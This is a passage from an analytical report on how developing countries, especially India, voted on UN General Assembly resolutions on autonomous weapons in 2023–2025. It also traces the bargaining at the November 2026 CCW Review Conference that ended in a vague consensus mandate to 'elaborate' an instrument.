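**Alignment with Russia or the United States** explains the least. India and Russia both voted against the resolution in 2023. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) records that Russia voted no again in 2024, but India abstained that year and voted in favour in 2025. The United States supported the 2023 resolution, while its partners Türkiye and Saudi Arabia abstained. Cuba and Venezuela, both close to Russia, sponsored the 2025 draft, according to the UN General Assembly. Alignment might explain the position of Mali, which joined Russia and Belarus in opposing separate paragraphs in 2023, but Mali gave no reason in that debate, so this too is an inference.

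**Regional rivalry** clearly affects India's statements. India reminds other states that countries face "differing security realities", and in 2023 it objected to a reference to regional stability. It calls the idea of preserving a regional balance in defence capabilities "unrealistic and unacceptable" (Permanent Mission of India, *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee*, 2024). Its working paper also asks states to deal with governments that aid terrorists, a request probably aimed at Pakistan.

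Pakistan faces the same rivalry as India but wants a treaty. It calls an arms race costly and may expect to fall behind in one, though it has not said so. Both countries defend landmines as useful for guarding long borders. This suggests that a weapon's expected military value matters more than the rivalry.

**A preference for a consensus forum** fits India's stated reasons and helps explain its changing votes. It does not explain why a state would resist a treaty within that forum. Pakistan, Argentina and the Philippines all prefer the CCW, yet they want a binding protocol there. Iran has no veto in the CCW to protect. The preference also does not explain India's drafting requests in Geneva, where the forum was not in dispute.

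**Weapons programmes and exports** explain those requests better. India's proposals would protect weapons already in use, future development and the underlying software. Human Rights Watch staff count India and China among the heavy investors in military AI, and Türkiye and Iran export armed drones. None of these governments says it is protecting a weapons programme, so the motive is inferred. Brazil's delegate drew a similar inference in 2023, saying, without naming countries, that states with ambitions to develop the weapons wanted to understand their possibilities before accepting restrictions.

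This explanation fits Saudi Arabia less well, since it imports most of its arms, although a buyer may also want to keep its options open. It does not explain the positions of Pakistan, which makes and imports armed drones, or Brazil, which has an arms industry. Nor does it explain why India's vote changed between 2023 and 2025, since its military interest in AI had not faded. Most plausibly, India's weapons plans shape the rules it will accept in Geneva, and its attachment to the CCW shapes its votes in New York.

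## How did developing countries act when decisions were taken?

Most developing countries voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. India came to support them in stages, while Argentina, which had helped to propose a draft protocol in 2022, abstained in 2025. None of the three resolutions opened negotiations. The CCW parties could have opened them in Geneva in November 2026, but Russia and the United States objected, and the parties agreed on a much vaguer task instead.

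### The votes in New York

The figures in this table are for the full Assembly only. The First Committee votes some weeks earlier, and its totals differ because some delegations miss one of the votes and a few change sides.

| Date | Resolution | In favour | Against | Abstained | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 78/241 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Against |
| 2 December 2024 | 79/62 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
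| 1 December 2025 | 80/57 | 164 | 6 | 7 | In favour |

Like India, Mali voted against in 2023 and in favour in 2025. Niger and the United Arab Emirates abstained in 2023 and voted in favour in 2025. India explained its change, but the other three are not on Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes in committee in 2025. Mali and Niger also took no part in the committee's votes on separate paragraphs, so there is little evidence of how much of the text they support.

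The regions that had issued declarations mostly voted in line with them. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records how each state voted in committee on 6 November 2025, when the draft passed by 156 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. Of the 33 independent states of Latin America and the Caribbean, 26 voted in favour and two abstained. The other five cast no recorded vote, including Venezuela, which had co-sponsored the draft. Of the 15 states that belonged to ECOWAS at the start of 2024, all voted in favour except Cabo Verde, which co-sponsored the draft but did not vote. Six of the draft's 11 main sponsors were developing countries: Brazil, Costa Rica, Mexico, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka.

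Argentina and Nicaragua were the two Latin American states that abstained, and both abstained again in the full Assembly. Both had called for a binding treaty in 2023 as members of the Ibero-American group, whose leaders adopted nearly the same wording as the Belén Communiqué a month after it. Accounts differ on who endorsed the communiqué itself.

Argentina's government did not explain its abstention on the draft, but the vote looks like part of a wider change in foreign policy. President Javier Milei, who took office in December 2023, has moved the country closer to the United States. In the same session of the First Committee, Argentina, Israel and the United States were the only countries to vote against a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Alignment with a great power may explain a good deal about Argentina's votes on autonomous weapons, although it explains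 little about India's.

Burundi abstained in committee and then voted against the resolution in the full Assembly, alongside Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, it also opposed two other texts that day, one on military AI in general and one on the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Burundi may therefore object to the Assembly's work on military AI as a whole, rather than specifically to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

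### Why a yes vote was not a vote for a treaty

A government could vote for all three resolutions without committing itself to a treaty. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and in 2024 it arranged informal consultations for the following year. In 2025 it encouraged further exchanges and urged the CCW parties to finish the elements their experts were drafting. In that last request the Assembly mentioned "future negotiations", but it set no date for them and did not say that they should produce a binding instrument.

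The 2025 paragraph votes show more clearly what states supported. The figures below give votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. India's votes are from the committee stage, because Reaching Critical Will gives only totals for the full Assembly's paragraph votes.

| Paragraph | First Committee | Full Assembly | India in committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on a binding instrument | 135-3-14 | 140-3-14 | In favour |
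| Urges CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 135-5-13 | 138-5-14 | Abstained |
| Affirms that international law, including human rights law, applies | 140-0-9 | 147-0-9 | Abstained |
| Calls for a comprehensive multilateral approach and further exchanges | 142-0-10 | 147-0-10 | Abstained |
| Whole text | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 | In favour |

India conceded nothing by voting to "note" the Secretary-General's calls, because noting a call in a UN resolution records that someone made it without agreeing with it. Its abstention on future negotiations is better evidence of its position. India also abstained on further exchanges, which fits its long-standing objection to parallel talks outside the CCW, since that paragraph could justify more meetings in New York. It supported the other seven paragraphs that went to a vote.

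Of the 156 states that voted for the whole text in committee, 133 also voted for the paragraph on future negotiations. Eight abstained on it: India, Nepal and Paraguay, along with Japan, South Korea, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania. The remaining 15, ten of them African, did not vote on it. Their delegates may simply have been out of the room, as small missions often cannot cover every vote.

The states that abstained on the whole text also held quite different positions. Nicaragua voted for the paragraphs on the Secretary-General's calls and on future negotiations, so its abstention does not show that it had turned against a treaty. Argentina voted against the paragraph on future negotiations, as did Belarus, Israel, Russia and the United States. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained on all 11 paragraphs as well as on the whole text. China has said it wants a binding ban when conditions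 are right, but it used none of these votes to support a step towards one.

### From "future negotiations" to "advance to negotiations"

Some states were willing to go further than the resolution. At the GGE's September 2025 session, Brazil spoke for 42 countries in a joint statement quoted by Automated Decision Research. They said they were "ready to move ahead" to negotiations in the CCW, using the rolling text as a starting point, and asked all other parties to join them. The group submitted the statement to the CCW parties' annual meeting in November.

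The 42 countries that joined the statement were far fewer than the 138 that voted for the paragraph on future negotiations in the full Assembly. The smaller number is probably a better measure of firm support at that time, because each country had to put its name to a specific next step in a forum that could take it. Even so, the statement referred to "an instrument" and left its legal form open. Brazil's part in the statement was consistent with its refusal to join the cluster munitions treaty, which other governments had negotiated outside the CCW.

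On 29 October 2026, the First Committee adopted the sponsors' new, stronger draft by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The text asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering autonomous weapons, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Løvold does not name the states that abstained or report how India voted.

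The 163 votes should be compared with the 156 in committee in 2025, not the 164 in the full Assembly. Support therefore rose slightly, although the request had become more demanding. However, the Assembly was still asking another body to act, and the phrase "an instrument" again allowed for something weaker than a treaty, so a state that wanted negotiations on voluntary guidelines could have voted yes.

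### Two plans for a protocol

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were due to decide at their Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, what would follow the Group of Governmental Experts. Latin American diplomats were behind both main plans for a treaty.

Brazil, Mexico and Panama, with Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, proposed that a group open to all parties negotiate a new protocol within a year. The group would meet for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft to that year's annual meeting. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, notes that the seven did not propose specific prohibitions. They wanted the negotiators to build on the elements the GGE had agreed in September. This made the plan easier to support, but postponed the dispute over whether to ban weapons that target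 people, a ban the Caribbean states had asked for.

The second plan came from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee handling the question. On 23 October, Schialer circulated a draft mandate for 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 more in 2028, ending with a draft protocol. It allowed five more days of talks than the seven countries' plan and a year longer to finish. It kept the two features treaty supporters cared about most, a deadline and a binding result.

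Other developing countries had pressed for the same things in New York. Egypt told the First Committee that negotiations should end within a "fixed, determined timeframe". At a separate event, Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, called for "effective rules that preserve meaningful human control".

### The week in Geneva

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Once the parties turned to the mandate, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. These figures come from Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Løvold plainly wants a treaty, and much of the account relies on what delegates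 said about closed meetings.

Counts of the treaty's supporters vary. In the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Guardian reported more than 100, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Human Rights Watch's September count of 70 covered parties in favour of moving to negotiations, so the difference between 70 and 98 does not mean that nearly 30 governments changed their minds in two months.

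Pakistan told the conference on Tuesday that the decision before it "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Like India, Pakistan wants to keep the subject in the CCW. A failure to open negotiations would be especially awkward for both governments because it would strengthen the case for taking the subject elsewhere.

Over the next four days the text lost most of its content. The table follows the main versions in Løvold's account.

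| Version | What the parties would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
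| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

Between the Friday and Saturday versions, treaty supporters first offered a plain protocol. They then offered an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that the parties would presume to be a protocol, and later dropped that presumption. By 2:00 the text no longer guaranteed that any part of the result would be binding.

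The delegates also argued about the purpose of the rules. One version would have had them mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". The purpose mattered as much as the legal form, because a binding protocol that only restated humanitarian law would give Caribbean and West African governments little they do not already have.

### Who blocked the mandate

Russia made the last objections. It reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States had helped weaken the earlier versions. Before the conference, both governments had said they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

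Washington's share of the blame is less certain. Løvold holds both the United States and Russia responsible, while the Guardian, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, attributes the collapse to Russian objections. Both accounts may be right about different parts of the week. The United States had already obtained many of the cuts it wanted by Friday night, and nobody outside the room can tell whether it would have accepted the word "negotiate" if Russia had.

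The consensus rule makes India's position just as hard to judge. Løvold's account of the bargaining does not mention India. India may have been ready to accept negotiations, since they would have taken place in its preferred forum. It may also have had serious doubts but no need to voice them, because one firm objector can stop a proposal and Russia was already objecting. A recorded vote would have forced India to choose, as the votes in New York did.

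Treaty supporters such as Brazil, Mexico and Panama could also have vetoed the final text, as could any other party. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". The supporters accepted the text anyway, probably because they judged that a weak process was better than none. A refusal would have left the CCW without a mandate and would not have produced a treaty.

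### What the parties agreed

The conference ended shortly before 5:00 on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status undecided. The instrument could become the CCW's sixth protocol, a set of voluntary guidelines, or something in between. The parties last adopted a protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war.

News reports described the same decision very differently. Bot Mutiny reported in its headline that the talks had collapsed. A story by the AFP news agency, published in The New Indian Express as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), presented the decision as a step towards an agreement. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, called the decision an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years.

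AFP's reading has some merit. Under the 2023 mandate the experts could only formulate elements of an instrument, and now the parties are supposed to write the instrument itself. Diplomats also use the word "elaborate" for drafting treaties. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted five years later. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, and the committee could vote if consensus failed. The Geneva mandate doesn't name a convention as the goal or allow a vote if consensus fails. Russia or the United States can object to any rule during drafting, and again when others propose making the result binding.
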